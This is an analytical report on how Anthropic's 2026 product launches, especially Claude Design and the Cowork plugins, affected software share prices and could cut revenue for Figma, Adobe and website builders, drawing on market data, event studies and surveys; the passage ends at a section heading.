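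Wix's shares rose nearly 16% in the week Anthropic's tool was in the news, from about $65.30 on 13 April to $75.55 on 20 April. They ended the month down 17%, so they must have lost about 28% outside that week. The analysts' downgrades and the unpopular buyback are more likely to have caused that loss than Claude Design.

The same caution applies to the year's losses. When Reuters reported on the shares on Friday, Figma had fallen 49.1% since the start of 2026 and Adobe 29.6%. Figma began the year at about $37.40, so Friday's fall of $1.42 was less than a twelfth of its loss for the year to that point.

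### From research preview to a standard part of Claude

More than one million people used Claude Design in its first week, according to an Anthropic figure reported in TechRepublic's *Anthropic Adds Brand Controls, Code Sync to Claude Design*. That is fast adoption for a tool open only to paying subscribers. But the count includes people who tried it only once, and it doesn't measure how many users had been paying for Figma or Adobe, or how many of those stopped paying.

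Anthropic released the first major update to Claude Design in June. *Anthropic's design assistant now works better with its coding agent* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the main change, a closer connection to Claude Code. At launch, teams could only send designs from Claude Design to programmers. After the update, they could also bring the components of an existing app into Claude Design, or turn finished code back into a prototype for others to comment on. The update also gave large companies an administrator role that can approve a single design system and lock it against changes, so that, for example, marketing and product teams don't work in slightly different versions of the company's style.

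*Anthropic overhauled Claude Design to fix the handoff* reported that Alfie Martin, a designer at ABM Industries, disagreed with an engineer about whether the handoff now worked well. A design can look right on the canvas and still need a lot of work in the code, so designers and engineers may judge the same result differently.

The June update also let users send their designs to Adobe, Wix and Gamma, three of the companies that journalists had named in April as the tool's competitors. Users can start a flyer in Claude and finish it in Adobe Express, or connect a design to Wix's systems for running a website. In late 2026 Anthropic's product page, *Claude Design*, carried endorsements from Adobe and Wix. The help page listed more destinations, but not Figma or GoDaddy.

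On 16 September, Anthropic moved Claude Design into ordinary conversations with Claude and opened it to users of the free plan, according to its *Release notes*. The company told Reuters that users had been frustrated at having to choose the right tool for each task (*Anthropic To Fold Claude AI Features into One Interface, Launches Document Tools*, 2026). Someone discussing a sales proposal with Claude could now ask for a one-page version without opening another program. Anthropic was phasing out the separate app that had struck Keegan as a strategic signal, and the app's site closes on 14 December 2026.

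The tool left beta on 8 October. By then, people had made more than 45 million documents, slide decks and designs in the three weeks since the change, or about two million a day, according to Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many were designs, and a text document made in Claude does not take business from Figma. A week later, Anthropic also turned the tool on by default for Enterprise customers, which removed the main limit on its use in large companies.

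Anthropic's help page lists other weaknesses. Comments sometimes fail to appear, very large codebases may slow the tool down, and there is no version history, so a user who wants to keep an earlier design has to ask Claude to save it before trying something else. Editing by two people at the same time is "still basic and may not work reliably". That is a serious shortcoming for design teams that spend the day in the same file, who are Figma's core customers, though it hardly matters to a product manager working alone on four screens.

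## Why did AI announcements move software shares so strongly in 2026?

By April, investors had spent three months watching software shares fall after Anthropic released tools for office work. In early February, shares in companies that sell legal information and services fell 13 to 20% in one day after Anthropic published free plugins. Shares in security software companies fell similarly later that month. The companies closest to each new tool usually lost the most, so investors probably had a real reason to sell, but they also sold shares in many companies that had little to do with the tools.

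### January: Cowork and weak results

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for people who don't program, on 12 January. The user gives it access to a folder, and it can sort the files, turn screenshots of expenses into a spreadsheet or draft a report from scattered notes. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), it has the same foundations as Claude Code. At first only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, thought it could threaten dozens of startups.

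Software shares did not fall suddenly after Cowork appeared, but they slid throughout January. Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, found the later reaction to Cowork's plugins surprising because Cowork itself had not unsettled the markets. The S&P North American software index lost 15% in January, its worst month since October 2008. Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’* reported that Cowork had greatly intensified fears that had existed for months.

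Weak results also pushed software shares down. Of the software companies in the S&P 500 that had reported by 3 February, only 71% had beaten revenue expectations, compared with 85% across the technology sector. Microsoft's shares fell 10% on 29 January because slower growth in its cloud sales made investors question its spending on AI. ServiceNow and SAP gave investors further reasons for caution. On 2 February, the broker Piper Sandler downgraded Adobe and two other software companies. Its analyst worried about two popular predictions, that customers would need fewer user licences and that they would write their own software with AI. Either prediction could limit how much investors would pay for each dollar of a software company's earnings.

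Investors were also selling technology shares in general before Anthropic's next release. Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters that money was moving into energy, industrial and consumer-goods companies, and that bets against software shares had risen over three months.

### The plugins and the crash of 3 February

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released eleven free plugins for Cowork. A plugin is a set of files with instructions, commands and connections to other software that prepares Claude for one kind of work. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists plugins for law, finance, sales, marketing, data analysis, customer support, product management, biology research, everyday office tasks, document search and creating other plugins, but none for design.

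The legal plugin reviewed contracts, sorted non-disclosure agreements and tracked compliance. Damien Behan, technology director at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman that it was effectively a set of prompts that would work with any language model and resembled those law firms already used. The one difference he saw was that Cowork could read a firm's own files.

The wider market rose on Monday. On Tuesday 3 February, before trading opened in New York, traders began to attribute steep falls in London to the release on Anthropic's website, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI Tool Sparks Selloff From Software to Broader Market* (2026). By the end of the day LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services online, had lost 19.7%. Reuters' *Claude Cowork AI Agent Deepens Software Sector Selloff* (2026) reported that RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, had lost 14% and its Dutch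 competitor Wolters Kluwer about 13%. Thomson Reuters, which owns the competing database Westlaw, fell nearly 18% at one point and closed nearly 16% lower.

The selling went well beyond law. The financial data companies FactSet and Morningstar lost 10.5% and 9%, and the advertising group Omnicom lost 11.2%. Goodman said Adobe, Salesforce and DocuSign fell by between 7% and 11%. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reported that shares in investment firms such as Apollo and KKR fell by 3% to 11% because investors worried about the firms' loans to software companies. The S&P 500 lost only 0.84%. Investors were also concerned about competition from Apple, according to InvestmentNews' *AI fears slam software stocks as Anthropic, Apple sharpen competition* (2026).

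The episode's nickname dates from the same day. Jeffrey Favuzza, on the equity trading desk at the investment bank Jefferies, told Bloomberg that he and his colleagues called it the "SaaSpocalypse", an apocalypse for software-as-a-service stocks. Bloomberg's article describes prices before the New York market opened, so Favuzza was naming several weeks of selling, not just Tuesday's crash.

Few of the losses reversed quickly. The London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data, fell nearly 13% on Tuesday and regained 5.8% on Thursday. RELX rose 2.9% on Thursday but was still almost 13% below its price before the crash. Thomson Reuters gained nearly 2% on Wednesday, then lost 5.6% on Thursday even though it raised its dividend and reported results roughly in line with forecasts. In the United States, the S&P 500 software and services index lost another 0.7% on Wednesday and 4.6% on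 Thursday.

### Security software, a partial rebound and Mythos

On 20 February, Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code Security, which scans a company's code for security flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. Conventional scanners check code against a database of known types of flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026).

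JFrog, which helps companies manage and check the software components they use, lost nearly 25% that day. CrowdStrike fell nearly 8% and Okta more than 9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). The selling continued on Monday 23 February. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* reports that CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell around a further 11%, while B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) puts the falls at nearly 10%.

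On 24 February, Anthropic announced Cowork plugins that connect directly to software from DocuSign, Salesforce, Intuit and others. The chief executive of Thomson Reuters joined a customer panel at the event, and LexisNexis said it was adding Anthropic's legal plugin to its own AI product. Shares in Thomson Reuters rose 11%, RELX 5.5%, and DocuSign and LegalZoom more than 2%. All four remained below their pre-crash prices.

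The last episode before the design report began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos did not compete with any company's product, but investors could infer that Anthropic now had a much stronger model than those behind the February tools. Software shares fell over the next few days, with Figma down about 14%, before the rally of 13 April. The timing is consistent with Mythos causing the fall, but news of the war between the United States and Iran was also moving share prices in those weeks.

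### Why the estimates of the loss differ

The most common figure for February is $285 billion, and others run to $1 trillion. They measure different groups of companies over different periods.

| Loss | Companies counted | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February | Bloomberg |
| About $830 billion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 4 February | Reuters |
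| About $1 trillion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 5 February | Singh and Ahmed |

*Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) also reported a loss of almost $1 trillion, but for the companies in the software fund IGV over seven days.

Some accounts attribute the $285 billion loss to the wrong companies. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* gives it as the S&P software index's loss on 3 February. But a loss of $830 billion was nearly 13% of that index, so its members were worth about $6.4 trillion at the start of the slide, and a one-day fall of nearly 4% would be about $230 billion. Goodman says Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and related legal technology companies lost $285 billion over five days. Their shares fell around 15%, so the companies would have to have been worth $1.9 trillion, far more than they were.

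The larger figures also include losses that came before the plugins. The $830 billion figure counts from 28 January, so it includes Microsoft's 10% fall the next day. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, therefore attributes too much of the fall to Anthropic.

Percentages also vary with the starting date. By 9 April, IGV had fallen more than 27% since New Year. The S&P 500 software index was already 26% below its October peak on 4 February, and *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* gives the same index's loss as 25% between 12 January and 23 February. Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, wrote in late March that software shares were about 8% below their level at the end of January. Since they had already fallen 15% in January, they were down about 22% since New Year.

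The indexes also have different members. The S&P 500 version holds only large companies, and Microsoft's results affect it heavily, while the broader indexes include smaller software companies. The exact date also mattered in mid-April, because IGV's rally on 13 April alone equalled about 4% of its value at New Year.

### What the market studies found

Newspapers tend to report on the companies whose shares fell most. A few researchers have instead compared groups of companies they chose in advance, though none of their studies deals directly with design software.

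*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) studied 31 companies around 24 February. Anthropic had been promoting Claude Code as a way to modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still depend on, and IBM's shares had just had their steepest one-day fall since 2000. Gong sorted the companies into three groups: eight that earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems, such as IBM and Accenture; sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems; and seven large technology companies that served as a benchmark. The study compared each company's return with the benchmark's from the day before the event to the day after.

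The service companies lost 6.4% on average relative to the benchmark, and the financial companies lost 2.6%. Gong scored how often each company's annual and quarterly reports mentioned old systems, but the score did not reliably predict the company's loss. How a company earned its money seems to have mattered more than how much old technology it discussed, which supports the idea that investors distinguished between companies.

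The financial companies' losses are harder to explain, because cheaper modernization should help a bank that has to pay for it. One possible cause is an essay by Citrini Research that spread widely over the weekend before Monday 23 February. It described a hypothetical crisis in 2028 in which AI had pushed American unemployment above 10%, which would be bad for lenders. Shares in DoorDash and Uber fell that day.

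Nearly the whole effect came on Monday 23 February, when investors were also reacting to the Citrini essay and still selling security companies. If Gong starts the count on the 24th instead, the service companies' loss shrinks from 6.4% to 0.9%, and the financial companies show a small gain. Gong calls the exercise exploratory, which seems right.

The study has a more basic limit for design software, because Adobe is one of its seven benchmark companies. If fear of Anthropic lowered all seven share prices together, Gong's method would subtract that fall from every other company's return and show no fall for the benchmark group.

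Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied many events instead of one. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models, and combined weekly growth in usage, spending and number of users into an index. They then used 13 weeks of prices to estimate how strongly each company's shares moved with the index, after allowing for movements in the overall market. They classed the top fifth of companies on this measure as high-exposure and the bottom fifth as low-exposure.

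The high-exposure group outperformed the low-exposure group by 1.7% between a release and five trading days later, across 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. In weeks without a release, the high-exposure group gained about 0.3% more, so releases seem to widen the differences between companies.

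Part of the gap opened before the release date, possibly because investors often hear of a model in advance, as they did with Opus 4.7 through The Information's report. However, general enthusiasm for AI shares in those weeks would produce the same pattern.

High exposure in this study means that a company's shares tend to rise when people use more AI, not that AI threatens the company. The most exposed company in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which makes advertising software, while the average exposure of high-technology companies was close to zero. These results make it hard to justify selling software shares as a group whenever AI improves. But the study covers model releases, and Claude Design was a finished product sold to designers' employers. The results don't show how shares respond when a lab enters a particular market.

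*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) addresses that question more directly by comparing two Chinese models. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, was priced at less than a twentieth of OpenAI's comparable model, which investors took as a sign that good AI might need far fewer chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was also close to the best models in ability but cost about as much as its American competitors. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% around each release. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 17.0% around the release of R1 and 4.6% around that of K3. The worst falls around K3's release were at two Chinese companies that, like Moonshot, mainly sell AI models, with Zhipu losing 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%.

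Alibaba and Tencent also develop AI models, but they lost only 0.7% and 1.3%. Taboga attributes this to their complementary assets, the other things a company needs to make money from a model, such as existing customers, computing capacity and related products. A new competitor takes less from a company that has plenty of these.

The same argument fits April fairly well. Adobe had a much wider range of software to fall back on than Figma, and its shares fell much less on the day Anthropic launched Claude Design. But Taboga makes no causal claim, and the returns Taboga reports are not adjusted for the market or for other news. Both periods were also in an earnings season. The comparison is only an analogy, because the study concerns AI labs competing with one another, whereas Figma buys models from labs.

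*The Gross Margin Paradox* (Sharma, 2026), a larger study, looks at the February crash itself. It found an average abnormal return of −21.3% among 135 SaaS companies in 18 countries after the plugins came out. On the first day, the companies that fell most were those whose shares usually swing most with the market. Over five days, gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying the product, mattered more. A high margin is normally a sign of strength, but Sharma suggests that investors began to see it as a sign that a company's value lay in software that AI could copy. Design software usually has high gross margins because serving one more user costs little, so by this measure companies like Adobe and Figma would look vulnerable.

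### Information or overreaction

Investors who defended the selling were worried about what might follow Anthropic's legal plugin, and did not claim that the plugin itself would bankrupt Thomson Reuters. Michael O'Rourke of Jonestrading told Ford and Reinicke that he didn't think the fall was an overreaction, because after two years of talk about AI changing the world there were now signs of it in practice. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, wrote that sales, marketing or finance might be next after legal technology. On this reading, the plugin's quality hardly mattered, because its release had shown investors that Anthropic would sell tools for particular professions and could make them quickly.

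Thomas Shipp of LPL Financial made a milder argument. He told Bloomberg that the range of possible growth rates for software companies had widened, which made fair prices harder to judge. Strong quarterly results could not remove that uncertainty, because a company could still lose its market five years later. Michael Kennedy, who runs legal technology research at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, thought the falls reflected doubts about the companies' future growth more than about their survival.

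Others thought the news was too minor to justify selling the whole sector. Vivek Arya of Bank of America called the selling "indiscriminate" and "logically inconsistent", according to Kahn. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that AI agents would use existing software to do their work. Huang sells chips to AI companies and has a reason to want investors calm, but Mark Murphy, who covers software companies for JPMorgan, also saw an "illogical leap" from one plugin to the replacement of essential business software. Talley Leger of The Wealth Consulting Group pointed out that better AI tools should also make software cheaper to produce, which would help software companies' profit margins.

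Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson said such selling can feed itself, because a fall large enough to be noticed leads other people to sell. The Star's *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) reported that Toby Ogg of JPMorgan found little interest among investors in buying after the fall.

The order of the losses on 3 February supports the first reading. Legal companies fell most, and FactSet, Morningstar and Omnicom also match entries on Anthropic's list of plugins. Even the investment firms had a real connection through their loans. Blind panic would not have produced this order. JFrog's fall in the security episode also supports this reading, because its business was closer to code checking than CrowdStrike's or Okta's.

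But other falls that day made less sense. Nvidia lost 2.8%, although it should sell more chips if AI replaces other companies' software. Dubach (2026) argued in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* that investors were making two incompatible bets, that spending on AI would fail to pay off and that AI would destroy the software industry. But different investors could have made each bet, and some were probably just cutting risk. Either way, Nvidia's fall was not a considered response to a legal plugin. In the security episode, Barclays similarly objected that Claude Code Security did not compete with any of the companies the bank covered.

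The rebound of 24 February is the best evidence that investors had read Anthropic's plugin announcement of 30 January carelessly. Thomson Reuters shares, which had fallen 16% on that announcement, rose 11% on news that Anthropic wanted to connect its tools to established software. But the January announcement had already described plugins that draw on a company's existing tools, including a sales plugin linked to its customer database. The new partnerships added names and commitments, but Thomson Reuters' prospects probably changed less than its share price did.

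Prices did not recover over the following weeks, as they should have if the fear had been baseless, and the sector reached new lows in April. This supports the first reading less than it seems to, because Anthropic kept releasing products, and each release could have prompted another overreaction before the last had faded. In early February, neither ServiceNow nor Salesforce had told investors that it was losing customers to AI.

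Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* called the security selloff both accurate and overreaching, and the February crash fits that description too. Investors mostly identified the right companies, but they also sold many others. Sharma's results suggest that investors sold broadly on the first day and discriminated more between companies over the next few days.

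Desktop publishing, which let companies lay out and print their own documents, is also a precedent in which both camps would have been partly right. Kahn recounts that the number of American print shops rose to a record 62,000 in 1995 and employment in printing peaked in 1998, although many people had expected commercial printers to disappear. But specialist jobs such as typesetting declined, and competition among so many shops cut profit margins until the industry consolidated. An investor who sold printing shares because they wrongly expected customers to vanish might still have been right to sell.

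Adobe's shares show how much investors were selling software companies as a group in February. Adobe lost at least 7% on 3 February, the day after Piper Sandler's downgrade, although none of the eleven plugins was a design tool. On 14 April, when The Information reported that Anthropic was preparing one, Adobe lost 1.9%. Its shares had fallen so far by then that investors may have already priced in such a tool. Investors may also have been getting better at judging which of Anthropic's products threatened which companies.

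## How could an AI lab's tool take revenue from design and website software?

An AI lab's tool could take revenue from design and website software companies in five ways, sometimes without customers leaving. People who design only occasionally may stop needing a paid seat. Companies may employ fewer designers. A design tool included in an AI subscription may push prices down. Customers may build their own software or websites with coding agents. Customers may also start their work in an assistant such as Claude and open the design program only to finish it. Figma faces more of these risks than Adobe, Wix or GoDaddy. By autumn 2026, surveys suggested that AI was already stopping some software purchases, but neither American spending data nor Figma's seat figures showed customers leaving in large numbers.

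### Seats for people who are not designers

A product manager who can make a prototype in Claude has less reason to pay for a Figma seat. How much revenue Figma could lose depends on how many such people pay for seats, which the company does not publish. Figma reports that two-thirds of its monthly users are non-designers, but the share may differ among paid seats. Fortune (2025) gave the same two-thirds figure when Figma filed to go public, with 13 million monthly users.

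Non-designers make up two-thirds of Figma's users but probably bring in much less than two-thirds of its revenue. Figma counts anyone who opens one of its products during the month as a user, including people who only view files and pay nothing. It also counts developers as non-designers, and a developer who needs the exact measurements in a designer's file still needs access to that file, even if the product manager uses a different tool.

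Suppose a customer has 100 seats at the same price, non-designers hold 60 of them, and the customer drops half of those. It keeps 70 seats, and its spending falls by 30%. But Figma charges less for most non-designers. At the Massachusetts prices of $90 for designers, $35 for developers and $5 for others, the same cut has very different effects, depending on who holds the 60 seats:

| Holders of the 60 non-designer seats | Monthly bill before | Monthly bill after | Fall |
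|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people on $90 seats | $9,000 | $6,300 | 30% |
| 60 developers | $5,700 | $4,650 | 18% |
| 30 developers, 30 others | $4,800 | $4,200 | 12.5% |
| 60 others | $3,900 | $3,750 | 4% |

In the mixed case, Figma loses $600 a month when 30 non-designers leave, which is less than it would lose if seven designers left. The prices for small teams are closer together, so revenue from them falls by 21% in the mixed case.

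There is still one reason to take the 30% seriously. Figma's annual report lists Figma Make, its product closest to Claude Design, only under the full seat, the one designers use. A product manager who makes prototypes in Figma Make may therefore be on the most expensive seat, and prototyping is the kind of work Claude Design does best.

The best evidence that non-designers are staying comes from Figma's finance chief, Praveer Melwani. He said in Figma's *FQ2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that about two-thirds of customers paying more than $10,000 a year had added full seats since their previous renewal, a similar share to earlier quarters. At one of the world's largest technology companies, engineers now held more paid seats than designers.

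But those figures run only to the end of June, ten weeks after Claude Design came out. A customer that signed an annual contract in March would not yet have had a chance to cut seats. The figures also leave out the cheaper seats and don't show how many seats the other third of customers dropped.

Figma could also lose future seat sales. Much of its growth has come from employees who started using the product after hearing about it from colleagues. Until March 2025, users on some plans could upgrade themselves, and an administrator reviewed the new seats afterwards. Now an administrator has to approve each upgrade first. An administrator whose company already pays for Claude may well suggest trying it before approving another $90 seat. The lost sales would slow Figma's growth, but it would be hard to distinguish their effect from other causes of a slowdown.

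### Fewer designers

If AI makes designers and developers much more efficient, customers may employ fewer of them and buy fewer seats. The investment bank Piper Sandler cited this concern when it downgraded Adobe in February, and Figma mentions it in its annual report.

The number of designers a company needs is roughly the amount of design work it wants divided by the amount each designer can do. If AI lets each designer do 50% more, the company needs a third fewer designers for the same work, and would need all of them only if it wanted 50% more design work.

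Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, expects demand to grow that much or more. On the May earnings call, he argued that the hard part of making software is now imagining something worth building, rather than building it (Figma, 2026). In August, he added that AI models tend to give the expected answer, so products made with them look alike, and companies that want to stand out will need good designers.

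People are writing more software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) found that uploads of code to public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, rose 80% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with an earlier average of 15% a year. But much new software, such as small scripts, never needs a designer. In a 2026 survey, 77% of developers who build software for their own employers said they write such scripts.

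Fewer companies have reported job cuts from AI than expected them. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce employment at their organizations within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. This is mildly reassuring for Figma and Adobe, but the survey covers all jobs, not designers specifically, and 39% of the 2026 respondents expected cuts over the following year.

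Freelancers may be feeling the effect sooner. At Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, the number of active buyers fell 21.9% over the year to its latest quarter, and marketplace revenue fell 15.5%. Its management partly blamed AI, which had reduced demand for the work easiest to automate. Upwork, a competitor, lost only 4.1% of its active clients. Both sites sell many services besides design, so these figures are weak evidence of how many freelancers will stop paying for Photoshop.

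This could happen even if no AI lab sold a design tool, because Figma's own AI also makes designers faster. Field described the company's new agent as "a capable design intern", and unlike a human intern, it doesn't need a seat. Figma hopes to make up any lost seat revenue by charging for AI use beyond each seat's allowance, so a smaller team could cost a customer as much as a larger one did.

### A tool that comes with the subscription

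Anthropic's subscribers paid nothing extra for Claude Design. A company with no plans to leave Figma can still use this to bargain for a lower price when it renews its contract. Malo and colleagues similarly argue that when a company could build its own software, the vendor may have to lower its price long before it loses the sale.

A discount can cost the vendor more than cancellations because it applies to every seat, including those of designers who would never switch. In the mixed example above, a 12.5% discount costs Figma as much as losing half its non-designers.

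Figma raised the price of its full seat in March 2025. A year later, it warned in its annual report that competition might lead customers to expect all AI features in the basic subscription. In November 2026, the company widened access to its AI tools without charging more, according to EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices* (2026). Its shares fell 7% after hours, although its results had beaten analysts' estimates.

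Giving customers more for the same money is a kind of price cut, but competition may not have caused it. Figma's in-house AI model was doing twice its earlier share of the work, and Melwani had said in August that such models could be cheaper to run for the right tasks. Figma may have been passing on a saving to encourage people to use its AI. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, expects software vendors in general to spend their savings from AI on better products before they cut prices. If so, profit margins would be a better measure of price pressure than list prices. Fortune reported that Figma's gross margin fell from about 92% to 86% during 2025 because of the cost of running AI.

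The main counterargument is that the bundled tool is free only up to the subscriber's usage limit. EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) reports a survey of 534 senior American executives in April and May. Of those whose organizations were investing in AI, 82% said their organization was worried about token costs.

Few of them had cut back because of that worry. Among executives whose organizations used tools that need tokens, 37% said the costs had led them to consider a wider rollout of AI, and only 15% said a narrower one. The bundle is therefore probably most attractive to people who make a few slides or screens a month and never reach their limit, and a worse deal for a team that designs all day.

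EY also found that 82% expected per-seat pricing to become less relevant in their industry within five years. Customers may pay by use instead, so the finding does not mean that they expect to pay less, though investors could read it as bad news for Figma and Adobe. EY sells advice on changes like these, so it benefits if executives believe they are coming.

### Customers who build their own

The risk is different for the design companies and the website companies. A customer only needs a website to stop paying Wix, but to stop paying Figma or Adobe it would need to create a replacement for the program or find one that somebody else has created.

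Malo and colleagues set out the comparison a customer should make. Buying software costs the subscription, the work of connecting and administering it, and the cost of being tied to the vendor. Building it means paying for the development and testing, moving the data across, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. A customer should build only if

cost of building and running + value of anything lost by leaving the vendor < cost of buying

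where the middle term covers things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust. It can be negative if the customer prefers having control.

For most Figma customers, this comparison favours buying. The customer in the mixed example pays $57,600 a year for 100 seats. If a developer earning $150,000 a year spent 40% of their time maintaining a homemade replacement, maintenance alone would cost $60,000 a year. The customer would lose money even if AI wrote the first version for free. Building looks better for a company with thousands of seats, because maintenance costs grow much more slowly than the number of users.

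Klotz makes the same argument using a common rule of thumb that 60–80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after initial development. If that share is 70%, making development free would cut the total cost by only 30%. AI agents can do some of the maintenance too, but Klotz argues that checking the code, keeping it secure and adapting it to new needs still take a lot of human work.

Klotz's paper is a theoretical analysis without new data. It concludes that AI strengthens the case for building simple internal tools and software specific to one company, but hardly changes the case for building regulated or critical systems, such as a bank's accounts. Professional design software does not clearly belong to any of these groups, because it is complex, most companies need the same features, and few regulators are concerned with it. Its complexity is a good reason for companies to keep buying it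 rather than build their own.

Klotz thinks companies should build software that is simple and particular to their business, and a small company's website is much closer to that description. But Klotz also argues that organizations without enough technical skill can't realistically build their own software, however much they would save. Most of Wix's customers lack that skill now, but they may become able to build their own sites, because a tool that writes, publishes and repairs a site from instructions in ordinary language would leave them little to learn.

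Customers can also switch to a tool that does only the part of a program they use. Malo and colleagues give the example of an organization that uses a professional image editor only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files. A small tool could do all three. Adobe is therefore more likely to lose light users of Photoshop than photographers.

The Craft suite, the most ambitious attempt to use AI to replace Adobe's programs, was still unfinished in October 2026. It has twelve free programs, seven of them meant to replace Adobe products, including Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere. Its creators and their AI agents produced more than 2.6 million lines of code in twelve days of public development. But the project's own plans described all twelve programs as early versions and gave them a median rating of 50% ready for real work. Reviewers complained of missing features. Outsiders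 had downloaded the files more than four million times, but that count includes automatic updates and does not show that anyone cancelled an Adobe subscription.

### Why surveys and spending figures point different ways

The strongest sign that companies are building software instead of buying it comes from a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. The share was highest in technology companies, at 41%, and lowest in the public sector, at 17%. Technology companies are among the most important customers for a tool that helps teams design apps.

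Everyone who answered that question was from an organization that already used AI regularly, so the share among all organizations is probably a little lower. EY found that 87% of executives at organizations investing in AI said they had deployed or were testing programs to build their own software with it. But 72% said that problems with this software were slowing them down.

American spending data show no such shift. Malo and colleagues report that packaged (ready-made) software rose from 46.3% of business investment in software in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The remainder, software that contractors write to order, must have fallen from 39.7% to 37.1%, so packaged software gained share mostly from contractors.

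The survey and the spending data can both be right, because the survey counts organizations and the national accounts count dollars. If 100 companies each spend $1 million a year on software and 32 of them skip one $10,000 purchase, vendors lose $320,000, or about 0.3% of the total. That loss would be hard to see if total spending were growing by 10% a year.

The spending figures are also older than the survey. They stop at the end of 2025, before Anthropic released Cowork or Claude Design, and the survey took place in the middle of 2026. The figures therefore cannot reflect purchases that companies skipped in spring 2026.

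The US Bureau of Economic Analysis values software that companies write for themselves mainly by what they pay their developers. If the same ten developers use AI to write twice as much software, the official figure stays the same. The data could miss much of the growth in in-house software, though a large fall in software purchases should still show up eventually.

Most homemade software may also serve needs that no vendor was meeting. Of 13,338 developers who said they build software for their employers, only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor. That figure comes from a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, so it isn't directly comparable with McKinsey's 32%, and the difference between them doesn't show a trend. But the two results are compatible, since an organization can build fifty small tools and skip only one purchase.

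An alternative can grow quickly without reducing use of the original. Postman is a commercial program for testing the connections between pieces of software. Among Mac users of a popular installation tool, yearly installations of Bruno, a free competitor, rose from almost nothing to 54% of Postman's. Postman's own installations still more than doubled between 2019 and 2026.

None of this research measured spending on design software. It suggests that some companies now build software they would once have bought, but that the effect on vendors' total sales was still small. It gives little reason to expect Figma's customers to build their own replacement for it. Malo and colleagues think narrow tools will be the first to face competition from software that customers build themselves, and suggest checking by 2028 whether the share of builders replacing a vendor has risen above 18.6%.

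### Work that starts in the assistant

Suppose a company keeps Figma, but its employees now start every design in Claude. Designers open the results in Figma, correct them and pass them on. Figma is still useful, but fewer people open it, and Figma no longer controls which program they use for the next step.

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) predicts that people will use much business software through a personal AI interface. It describes an hourglass, with that interface at the top, a thin layer of shared standards in the middle and many specialized tools competing at the bottom. The user says what they want, and the AI picks the tools. A tool at the bottom can still earn money, but it is easier to replace because the user hardly notices which tool the AI used.

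Klein and Wieczorek's prediction holds only if checking the combined work of several tools does not get much harder as more tools are added. If each new tool creates new ways for the others to fail, a customer is better off with one large program. They also expect companies to keep the systems that store their important records. Their argument is so far only a theory, and both founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents, so they stand to benefit if it proves right.

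Figma has been preparing for work to start elsewhere. It offers an app inside both ChatGPT and Claude, and it supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. In the second quarter of 2026, agents' use of this connection to put work into Figma grew 75% from the previous quarter. More work is therefore starting outside Figma, but people still want to bring it there.

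Field argues that AI makes a shared workspace more valuable, because people working with their own agents produce different versions and become attached to them, and the team then needs somewhere to compare them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued more broadly in February that agents would use existing software. Both could be right about use and still be too optimistic about revenue, because it is not obvious who pays when an agent uses Figma. Field expects agents' connections to Figma to increase sales of AI credits. But Figma warns in its annual report that automated tools could let customers do the same work with fewer paid seats, and that customers may want to use their own AI accounts, which would reduce the AI use that Figma can charge for.

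Figma's loss could be small if the people who start in Claude would otherwise have had $5 seats, but serious if they would have had $90 seats. Figma would also have fewer chances to win new customers. Its product has spread because colleagues send each other Figma files, and people who receive a link to a Claude design are not introduced to Figma.

### How strong the incumbents' protections are

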